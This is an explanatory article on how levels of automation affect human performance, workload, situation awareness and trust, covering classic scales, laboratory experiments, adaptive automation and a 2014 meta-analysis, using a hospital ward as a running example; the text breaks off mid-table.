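# How levels of automation affect human performance and trust, from control rooms to AI agents

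## Levels of automation and what researchers measure

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do, whether that is gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. A level of automation describes how much of a given function the machine performs and how much authority it has over the person. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have graded automation this way since 1978. They began with remote-controlled undersea vehicles and went on to cockpits, control rooms, air traffic control and cars. They study how each level affects people's performance, workload, understanding of what is going on and trust in the machine. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, usually many in sequence, and someone has to decide which of those actions an agent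 may take alone.

Two days after abdominal surgery, a patient's blood pressure begins to fall. Someone has to notice the fall, work out the cause (possibly bleeding or infection), choose a treatment and give it. Machines can help with any of these steps. A bedside monitor can sound an alarm when the pressure drops below a limit. A program can combine the pressure with pulse, temperature and blood tests to display a probable diagnosis, then recommend a treatment, such as a litre of fluid. An infusion pump, which feeds liquid into a vein at a set rate, can start giving it. The hospital has to decide how much control the doctor keeps at each step. The pump might wait for a doctor to press a button, or start by itself and note this in the record.

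### The ten levels of 1978

Most later work starts from a scale in a report on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways for a person to control a submersible's arms and sensors from a distance. Divers were reaching the limit of the depths they could survive, and no robot of the time could handle an unfamiliar job alone, so the interesting arrangements were those in which a person and a computer shared the work. In one system at their MIT laboratory, an operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The computer could then repeat the routine, and the operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

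Sheridan and Verplank ordered such arrangements into ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases each level and applies it to the patient.

| Level | Who does what | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing the computer a finished decision to carry out | The doctor chooses the fluid and the rate and types them into the pump |
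| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | A screen lists fluid, a drug to raise the pressure, and further surgery |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The screen lists all of them and highlights fluid |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The screen shows only "give one litre of fluid" |
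| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The pump starts when the doctor presses "confirm" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | The pump starts in two minutes unless the doctor cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The pump starts, and a message goes to the doctor |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The doctor has to open the log to find out |
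| 9 | The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report | A message goes out only if the program classes the event as important |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The program settles whether to treat and whether anyone hears of it |

Several things change along this single scale. Up to level 4, the computer does more and more of the choosing, but nothing happens to the patient unless the doctor orders it. If the doctor does nothing, the pump stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6. That is a large difference for a doctor who is busy in the next room, though it is only one step on the scale. From level 7 upwards, the doctor can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the doctor learns about it later.

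A system can have a good deal of both automation and human control. For example, a pump can adjust the dose every minute within limits that a nurse sets and can change at any time. A single line also obscures this possibility, because it suggests that more automation means less human control.

Sheridan explained in 2018 that his scale was never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Canellas and Haga (2020) cite this explanation in their criticism of how car makers and regulators use levels. The idea of levels spread anyway, to the official levels of driving automation and more recently to scales of autonomy for AI agents.

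### Four stages, and a profile across them

The 1978 list mostly grades one function, deciding on an action and carrying it out. It has no obvious place for the alarm or the diagnosis program, because neither proposes any action on the patient. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, included both by splitting a task into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information.

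The first stage is acquiring information, which includes sensing, filtering and drawing attention to what matters. The second is analysing that information by combining several readings into an assessment. The third is selecting an action, and the fourth is carrying it out. On a hospital ward, the alarm belongs to the first stage, the diagnosis to the second, the recommendation to the third and the pump to the fourth. The stage of automation is the step that a machine supports, and at each stage the machine may do nothing, a little or everything. The stages are fairly independent. A hospital can fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor, or let a doctor's own diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of drug.

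A system therefore has a profile of levels, one for each stage, instead of a single number as on the 1978 scale. Here are the profiles of four possible systems for the ward, where 0 means no automation at a stage and 3 means full automation.

| System | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm monitor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis program: enters a diagnosis in the record by itself, offers nothing on treatment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
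| Treatment menu: shows some possible causes and some possible treatments | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic pump: diagnoses, chooses and treats | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" to compare how much automation systems have. By convention, one system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or a combination of higher levels and more stages. Under these rules, the alarm monitor has the lowest degree of the four and the automatic pump has the highest.

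The diagnosis program and the treatment menu can't be ranked, because the program has a higher level of automation but the menu reaches a later stage. Adding up the levels doesn't settle the order, since the totals depend on how each stage is weighted. With equal weights, the program scores 6 and the menu 5. If a step towards choosing a treatment counts three times as much as a step towards a diagnosis, the menu scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 and ranks higher. No one has established what the weight should be, and the steps within a stage may not be equal either. Designers also disagree on how many steps there are. One scheme, for European air traffic control, has five levels each for acquiring and analysing information, six for selecting an action and eight for carrying it out.

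Degree of automation is therefore only a rank order. An experimenter can say that one group of participants had more automation than another, but not how much more. Ranks also can't be compared between experiments, since the third-lowest system in one laboratory may do less than the second-lowest system in another.

The 2000 model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. It was based on the premise that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work, so a designer judging a profile has to examine its effects on the person as well as the machine itself.

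### What automation leaves to the person

The best-known reason to expect trouble is older than the four stages. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined how designers divide work between operators and machines in process industries, such as chemical plants. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable and inefficient automate everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

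Taking over from automation is harder than doing the job by hand all along. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, and an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have lost that skill. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need time to build up a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of the process, but an operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

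When an operator has to take over from the automation, something is probably wrong with the plant, and controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator therefore needs above-average skill despite having had less practice than average.

Bainbridge, drawing on earlier vigilance research, noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant monitoring, but someone then has to notice when an alarm is broken. Supervisors can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, even though the computer was given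 the job because human judgement was not good enough for it.

If the automatic pump on the ward correctly handles nineteen out of twenty falls in blood pressure, the doctor is left with the twentieth. That one is presumably unusual, and the doctor no longer gets to practise on the other nineteen.

Bainbridge's suggested remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of 1983 were relying on skills they had mostly learned on manual plants, which their successors would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

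Bainbridge based this argument on cases and earlier studies and did not test it as a whole, but it has lasted. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, traced them to the premises that no system is free of possible failure and that removing operators from a system does not remove human error. Both premises are hard to dispute. But Bainbridge mainly contrasted a person in control with a person who watches, and most of the ten levels lie between the two. The harm might grow steadily with the degree of automation, begin at a particular point, or stay small where the displays are good. The argument does predict a trade-off, with better results while the automation works and worse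 ones when it fails, and later experimenters looked for it.

### Measuring performance, workload and awareness

Researchers need two performance scores to look for the trade-off. One is routine performance, which is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works. They measure it by whatever counts as success in the task, such as the time to find a fault, the share of correct decisions, or the distance between a reading and its target. In a simulated ward, it could be the minutes until the patient's blood pressure is back in range. Because the score covers both person and machine, it may be high even when the person contributes very little.

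Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does the task after the automation has failed or the experimenter has removed it. Researchers usually keep the same measure, so in the simulated ward they would again measure performance in minutes, now with the recommendation screen off. A comparison group that works by hand throughout is valuable because, without one, slow manual performance might only mean that the case was difficult.

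What an experiment measures depends largely on how the automation fails. When a diagnostic system's screen goes dark, the doctor can see that it has failed, so the experiment tests the doctor's skill. A wrong diagnosis that looks like any other is hard to notice, so the experiment first tests whether the doctor checks it. A failure can surprise each participant only once, because they are on guard afterward, so the most realistic measurement may rest on a single event per person.

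Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. The usual way to measure it is to ask. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire which, according to NASA, Sandra Hart developed at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in during a task or straight after it. They rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and on the performance item a high number means a poor result, so that high always means more load. The participant then goes through the fifteen possible pairs of items and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. The overall score, as NASA's manual defines it, is the weighted average:

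workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where *r* is the rating of an item and *w* its weight. Suppose that a nurse on the simulated ward gives these answers.

| Item | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |

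The products add up to 970, so the workload score is 970 / 15, or about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be 50. The difference matters because many researchers skip the weighting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes skipping it as the most common change to the procedure and says such changes make results hard to compare between publications. Even so, use of the questionnaire is almost universal. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it and judged it easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences experimenters care about.

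The other way to measure workload is to give people a second task. While the nurse looks after the simulated patient, a light comes on now and then and the nurse has to press a button. Researchers assume that attention is limited, so they take slow or missed presses as a sign that the patient is taking up most of it. This method doesn't rely on self-reports, but a participant can do well on the lights by neglecting the patient. Experimenters therefore tell participants which task has priority and score both.

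Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The American engineer Mica Endsley proposed this definition and devised the standard test for it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and questions the participant. In a medical simulation, for example, the experimenter might ask what the patient's blood pressure is, whether its fall is more likely to come from bleeding or from infection, and where it will be in ten minutes if nobody does anything. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation at the freeze, and the task resumes.

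SAGAT requires a task that researchers can pause, which in practice means a simulator. It also depends on memory, so a nurse who cannot recall a number but knows where to find it within a second scores as unaware of it. Some studies skip the questions and infer a loss of awareness from behaviour, such as a participant's failure to notice the automation's mistake. This is easier, but if the missed mistake is the evidence for lost awareness, lost awareness cannot also explain why the participant missed it.

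### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance, two terms that researchers had long used loosely. Trust is the attitude that the automation will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the automation's output, checking it, overriding it or switching the system off. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

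Circumstances often keep people's reliance on automation from matching their trust in it. A nurse may fully trust an automatic pump but still inject a drug by hand because the patient is collapsing and the pump takes three minutes to set up. Lee and See note that people may lack the time to engage automation they trust, or the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. People may also rely on automation they don't trust. A doctor alone at night with thirty patients may think little of the diagnosis program but accept its diagnoses because there is no time to work through each case. Reliance can also depend on risk. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, models the intention to rely as the result of weighing trust against perceived risk, so a doctor with the same opinion of the program might accept its advice on a mild painkiller but double-check its advice on a blood thinner.

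Researchers measure trust through ratings, usually by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system". They observe reliance directly, by counting how often people follow the advice, hand over the task or look at the raw data. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists agreement, delegation and decision time among the behavioural measures of trust, along with bodily signals such as skin conductance, on the principle that people who trust a system follow it more and watch it less. This is reasonable on average, but it would lead researchers to mistake the night-shift doctor's acceptance of every diagnosis for strong trust. A study that reports only behaviour has therefore measured reliance, even if its title refers to trust.

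Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the automation is, rather than for as much trust as possible. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The corresponding failures in behaviour are misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers.

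An average can hide poor calibration. Imagine that the diagnosis program is right 95 per cent of the time about infections and 60 per cent of the time about bleeding, and that doctors rate their trust in it at 78 out of 100 for both. Their trust is close to the program's average accuracy, but it is too low for infections and far too high for bleeding. It lacks both resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely trust follows differences in capability, and functional specificity, their term for how far a person distinguishes one function of a machine from another.

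In experiments, complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Identifying it requires a standard for how much checking would have been right, because a person can miss a failure without being complacent. Suppose a program makes diagnoses and is wrong once in a thousand cases, and a doctor can catch any error with a one-minute check. If a missed error is as bad as losing 500 minutes of work, each check saves half a minute on average but takes a whole minute, so a sensible doctor will not check every case. If a missed error is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, each check saves five minutes on average, and the doctor ought to make it. A doctor who does not check will eventually miss an error in both situations, but is complacent only in the second.

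## Laboratory experiments with fixed and changing levels of control

Bainbridge contrasted a person in control with a person who only watches. In the 1990s Mica Endsley, who had devised SAGAT, and her colleagues began to test arrangements in between, to see whether people who keep part of the job cope better when the automation fails.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) is about the difficulty people have in taking over again when they are "out of the loop", meaning that automation has removed them from direct control. Participants did a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, could help with the decisions. The experiment compared five levels of automation. At the first level, participants decided alone. At the second, the system made a recommendation and participants decided.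 At the third, the system acted if participants agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless they objected. At the fifth, participants had no say. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

The more the expert system had been doing, the less well participants understood the situation and the longer they took to decide after the failure. A 2014 meta-analysis of eighteen experiments reports a rank correlation of −0.84 for both relations. A rank correlation runs from −1, when one order exactly reverses the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to +1, when they match. With five levels, the value would be −0.84 if, for example, manual control did best, full automation did worst and the three levels between them tied. If that was the pattern, keeping some control reduced the harm without removing it, and the kind of control people kept made little difference.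 Workload was unrelated to the level of automation.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, a doctor who only has to approve a treatment may glance at the readings instead of working through them to choose one. The results fit this explanation, but they show only that awareness and recovery were both poor at the same levels of automation. Researchers have since used simulated air traffic control to test whether a person's state before a failure predicts their recovery.

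### Who monitors, plans, chooses and acts

The 1995 levels all concerned who makes a decision. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work more finely, into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function. They wanted a scale that would suit piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote-controlled machines, where people pursue several goals at once with little time.

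| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
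| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Under Batch Processing, for instance, a person decides what to do and queues the jobs, and the computer carries them out. Under Rigid System, the computer draws up the options and the person can only pick one. A higher level number does not always mean a higher degree of automation. Level 3 automates implementation more than level 4 does but automates the generation of options less, so neither has the higher degree of automation. Levels 7 and 8 can't be ranked either, for the same kind of reason.

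*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) is an earlier paper that appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. There were always more boxes than anyone could eliminate, and a half-finished elimination earned nothing, so the students needed a strategy.

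Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions. If they divided the 120 trials evenly, each level had twelve, six of them with failures. With so few trials, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences between neighbouring levels.

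Help with implementing improved routine performance the most. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the planning and choosing and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where student and computer both generated options. Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse with this joint generation than when either the student or the computer generated the options alone. This may be because students had to read the computer's suggestions as well as think up their own while the boxes kept moving. Whether the student, the computer or both then selected an option made no significant difference to performance.

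The levels rank differently by the number of boxes that students let through, which was highest under manual control and lowest at levels 7 and 8. Level 8 includes joint generation, so although that arrangement reduced eliminations, it did not cause students to overlook more boxes. The best level therefore depends on whether a designer cares more about output or omissions.

When the automation failed, students recovered better if they had taken part in implementing, for example by selecting boxes one at a time. They took longest to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, after working at levels 3 and 8. Kaber and Endsley suggested that students who were lining up future jobs had stopped attending to the present one. Level 3 had some of the best routine performance but some of the worst recovery. This trade-off follows from Bainbridge's argument, but it occurred near the bottom of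 the scale as well as near the top. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the rank correlation across all ten levels was +0.64 between degree of automation and routine performance, but only +0.03 for performance after a failure.

The awareness results conflict with those of the 1995 experiment. Students understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer did some or all of the selecting, than at any other level, including manual control. What they perceived and how well they predicted what came next did not differ significantly between levels. Workload was also lower when the computer selected. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Navigators who no longer made the decision had little left to think about, whereas students who no longer had to choose among moving boxes had more time to look at them.

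### A puzzling workload score

The 2014 meta-analysis nevertheless counts the 1999 experiment as showing that workload rose with degree of automation, with a rank correlation of +0.80. This is hard to reconcile with lower workload when the computer selects. The computer takes part in selecting at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, all in the upper half of the scale. If workload was lower at those four levels and equal at the other six, the rank correlation would be −0.67. Moving level 7 below level 6 or above level 8 changes the figure slightly but leaves it negative.

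The scoring method is a likely explanation. To combine experiments that reported their results in different ways, the meta-analysis converts each result into ranks. For performance, the worst condition gets rank 1 and better ones get higher ranks, while conditions that do not differ significantly share a rank. If the coders also ranked this experiment's workload from worst to best, the lowest workload would have received the highest rank, and a score of +0.80 would mean that workload fell as automation increased. The experiment's awareness score, for which a high rank clearly means a good result, is also positive, at +0.60.

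The text of the meta-analysis treats +0.80 as a rise in workload, so if this explanation is right, the sign is wrong. This is an inference, because the meta-analysis reports the coefficient but not the ranks used to calculate it. Differences between individual levels might also matter. Still, +0.80 is poor evidence that automation increased the thirty students' workload, and reversing the sign would strengthen the pooled finding that more automation lowers workload.

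### Level against time

In these experiments, each level stayed fixed until the automation failed. Adaptive automation changes the level during the task so that a person gets help in busy periods and stays in practice during quiet ones. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) asked which matters more, how much the automation does while it is on or how long it is on.

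Participants did a dynamic control task while also monitoring a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level was on for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants controlled the task manually for the rest. The experimenters compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment, with thirty participants and levels 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 of the ten-level scale.

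Level and time affected different measures, with level largely determining situation awareness and performance on the main task. Batch Processing, the lowest automated level in the experiment, gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave higher awareness but did not improve performance or reduce perceived workload. The 2014 meta-analysis puts the relation between degree of automation and awareness in this experiment at only +0.26, which is consistent with awareness peaking at intermediate levels instead of rising steadily.

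The share of time under automation largely determined how demanding people found the main task and how well they watched the gauge. The longer the automation ran, the more attention they had to spare. Batch Processing was the best level overall, but not when automation ran for the longest time. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level from one experiment and the best timing from another will make the best combination.

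### Are intermediate levels best?

In 1997 Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels of automation could improve both performance and safety by keeping person and computer involved. The navigation experiment partly supports this, since awareness and recovery were worse at high levels. But manual control appears to have been at least as good as intermediate levels on both measures, so an intermediate level was preferable there only if the expert system helped while it was working.

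The box task gives less support to intermediate levels. Recovery was slowest at levels 3 and 8, which are both intermediate, and students understood the task as well under full automation as at levels 6 and 8. Most of the scale also counts as intermediate. If levels 2 and 3 produce the most eliminations and levels 7 and 8 the fewest omissions, both results favour intermediate levels, but they don't tell a designer which level to build. In the 2004 experiment, awareness was best at the intermediate levels, but this did not improve performance.

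These data better support advice about particular functions. If recovery from failure matters, people should keep carrying out some of the actions themselves. If time is short, having both the person and the computer generate options is risky. Even this advice is based largely on experiments with students doing short simulated tasks. In the box task, failures occurred three times in ten minutes, so after the first few the students had good reason to expect another. The ten-minute trials were also too short to show the loss of skill that can come from years of disuse. Both features probably make high levels of automation look safer than they would be in a control room.

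### What triggers a change of level

The 2004 experiment varied the share of automated time but set each share in advance. A working adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule for when to change the level. On the ward, four kinds of trigger might work as follows.

| Trigger | What the system watches | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Task demand | Events and the number of things to do | The pump takes over routine dosing when a second patient's alarm sounds |
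| Performance | Errors and delays | The pump takes over when the doctor has left two alarms unanswered |
| Physiology | Signals such as heart rate, pupil size and eye movements | The pump takes over when the signals suggest that the doctor is overloaded |
| Risk | How much harm the next action could do | The pump gives small doses by itself and asks before a large one |

Demand is easy to detect, but the same two alarms may overwhelm a new doctor and barely trouble an experienced one. A trigger based on performance responds to the individual, but only after something has gone wrong. Physiological signals might give earlier warning, but they are indirect, since running upstairs also raises a doctor's heart rate.

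The first three triggers give the machine more to do when the person is struggling, while a risk trigger gives the decision back to the person when the stakes are high. These can conflict in an emergency, when the doctor is overloaded and the next action is dangerous, so a system with both kinds of trigger needs a rule about which one takes priority. Some AI assistants now use a form of risk trigger, asking for approval only when they detect a risk.

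*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes the physiological approach as a loop. Sensors record signals such as heart rate variability, pupil size and brain activity, often alongside behaviour and the phase of flight. A model converts these into an estimate of workload, fatigue or vigilance. When the estimate approaches a threshold for overload or underload, the system switches automation on or off. An error at any step can change the level of automation at the wrong moment.

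Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, compared triggers for changing the level of control in a meta-analysis of 35 studies. Triggers based on the person's state did best, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Johnson cites experiments in which performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, possibly because people feel reprimanded when a machine steps in after a mistake.

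Overall, Johnson found that adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety-related measures by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75) and raised trust by about 0.40. These figures should be treated with caution. The comparison group had either fixed automation or none, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all. The three intervals are also equally wide, which would be a coincidence given that different sets of studies measured each outcome. Johnson also says that intermediate levels improved performance in the 2004 experiment, which is not what Kaber and Endsley reported.

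### The cost of switching

Whenever the level of automation changes, the person has to notice the change, work out who is now doing what, and pick up or let go of a task. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, looked for this added effort in three studies of forty people each. The studies used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which a person tracks a target with a joystick while watching gauges and warning lights, balancing fuel tanks and answering radio calls. Workload stayed higher for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. A system that switches often to reduce workload could therefore lose part of the benefit.

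How a switch happens also matters. Vogl and colleagues gave 24 US Army aviators a version of the same battery with automation that responded to estimated workload. Each aviator did four sessions. In two, the system forced the handover of a task, and in the other two the aviator could accept or decline it. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or left them out.

Aviators kept a much better understanding of the situation when they handed over tasks voluntarily (η² = 0.58, where η² is roughly the share of variation in scores associated with the factor). Voluntary handovers also improved trust (η² = 0.34), and aviators who had chosen to hand over a task spent less time needlessly watching it. The contrast between voluntary and involuntary handovers is close to the 1978 scale's distinction between a computer that acts with approval and one that acts without it.

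The more informative display increased workload (η² = 0.35) and produced no significant gain in trust. Aviators understood and anticipated events better without it (η² = 0.29). Johnson had recommended that adaptive systems always show their current mode and preferably their reasons. The aviators' results suggest that such explanations can do more harm than good when someone is already doing four things at once. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers with a plain display, and explanations on demand. Every session used adaptive automation, so the experiment cannot show whether a fixed level would have been better than any of the ways of switching it compared.

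### Three strategies compared

Designers can also let software learn when to step in. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies on the NASA battery. The "robot" was a program that could take over one of the four tasks at a time. A rule-based version stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded, and took the task farthest from the one the person was working on. A learned version followed a policy that the researchers had trained on the records of nine earlier participants, using data about the tasks and the person's physiology. An adapting version began with that policy and kept changing it during the session.

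Nineteen people each did two 52.5-minute sessions, with periods of low, normal and excessive load. Everyone used the rule-based version in one session and either the learned or the adapting version in the other, so only about ten people used each of those two. The table gives averages, and lower is better for workload, errors and failures.

| Measure | Rule-based | Learned | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
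| Trust, rated during the task (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I trust the AI", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "I can rely on the AI", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| Workload, NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures on gauges and lights (%) | 19.5 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Failures on fuel (%) | 5.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
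| Failures on radio calls (%) | 24.4 | 25.5 | 18.1 |

No strategy was best at everything. The learned version had the lowest workload and the best results on tracking and on the gauges and lights. The simple rules did best on fuel, which needs steady attention over a long period, and the adapting version did best on radio calls. The gap in workload between the learned and adapting versions was about 0.8 standard deviations. That is large, but with so few people in each group, the true difference could be zero.

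Trust ratings depended on when and how people were asked. During the task, people rated the learned version highest. Afterwards, the adapting version scored highest on most questions about competence and reliability, while answers to "I trust the AI" barely differed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the learned version consistently did better on trust, but only the ratings given during the task support this. Since different people used the learned and adapting versions, some of the disagreement may reflect who was in each group.

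The automation also performed its tasks almost perfectly, so participants never had to recover from a failure, and the experiment could not test whether high trust was misplaced. The experiment can rank three ways of adapting, but it cannot show that adapting helped because it had no manual or fixed-level session for comparison.

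## The 2014 meta-analysis of eighteen experiments

Recovery was hardest at different levels of automation in the navigation, box and gauge experiments, and each experiment had few participants per level. In 2014 four researchers from Berlin and the United States pooled eighteen experiments, including these three, to look for a common pattern.

The four researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), a reply to critics by three of the four and a colleague, describes a stricter rule, under which every experiment had also measured either recovery or situation awareness. But five of the eighteen have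 no value for either, so the evidence about failures comes from fewer than eighteen experiments.

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, such as the number of standard deviations between two groups' means. Few of the original papers reported them, and the researchers did not want to exclude the rest, so they used ranks instead.

### From results to ranks

For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at 0, and by result, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the measure used for the figures given earlier for the navigation and box experiments.

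Kendall's tau compares conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation has the higher result, and disagrees if it has the lower one. The formula is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(a × b)

where *a* is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *b* the number that differ in result.

In one of the eighteen experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students monitored the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, the student had to find the fault and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to control the affected part of the system by hand.

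One group of fourteen students worked without help throughout. The other three groups worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks and had an aid in the middle three. One group's aid diagnosed the fault. The second group's aid also recommended what to do, and the third group's aid carried out the whole procedure once the student confirmed it.

With the aids on, students identified a fault in 28.3 seconds if the aid only diagnosed, 28.5 if it also recommended, and 20.9 if it also acted. The 20.9-second time was significantly shorter than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The manual group was slowest. These results give the following ranks.

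| Condition | Rank for automation | Rank for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 2 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and action | 3 | 4 |

Four conditions make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and the sixth is tied on speed, so τ = 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. The meta-analysis does not report its ranks, but the ranks used here reproduce its published value for routine performance.

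For return-to-manual performance, Manzey and colleagues compared the last block with the first, so the measure includes only the three groups that had lost an aid. Students who had worked with the diagnosing or recommending aid kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those who had worked with the acting aid did slightly worse. In two of the three pairs of groups, the group with more automation had the worse result, and the third pair is tied, so τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82, which again matches the published value.

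### The lumberjack trade-off

The researchers averaged the taus for each measure and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. For workload, a negative tau means that people reported less workload when they had more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | One-tailed p |
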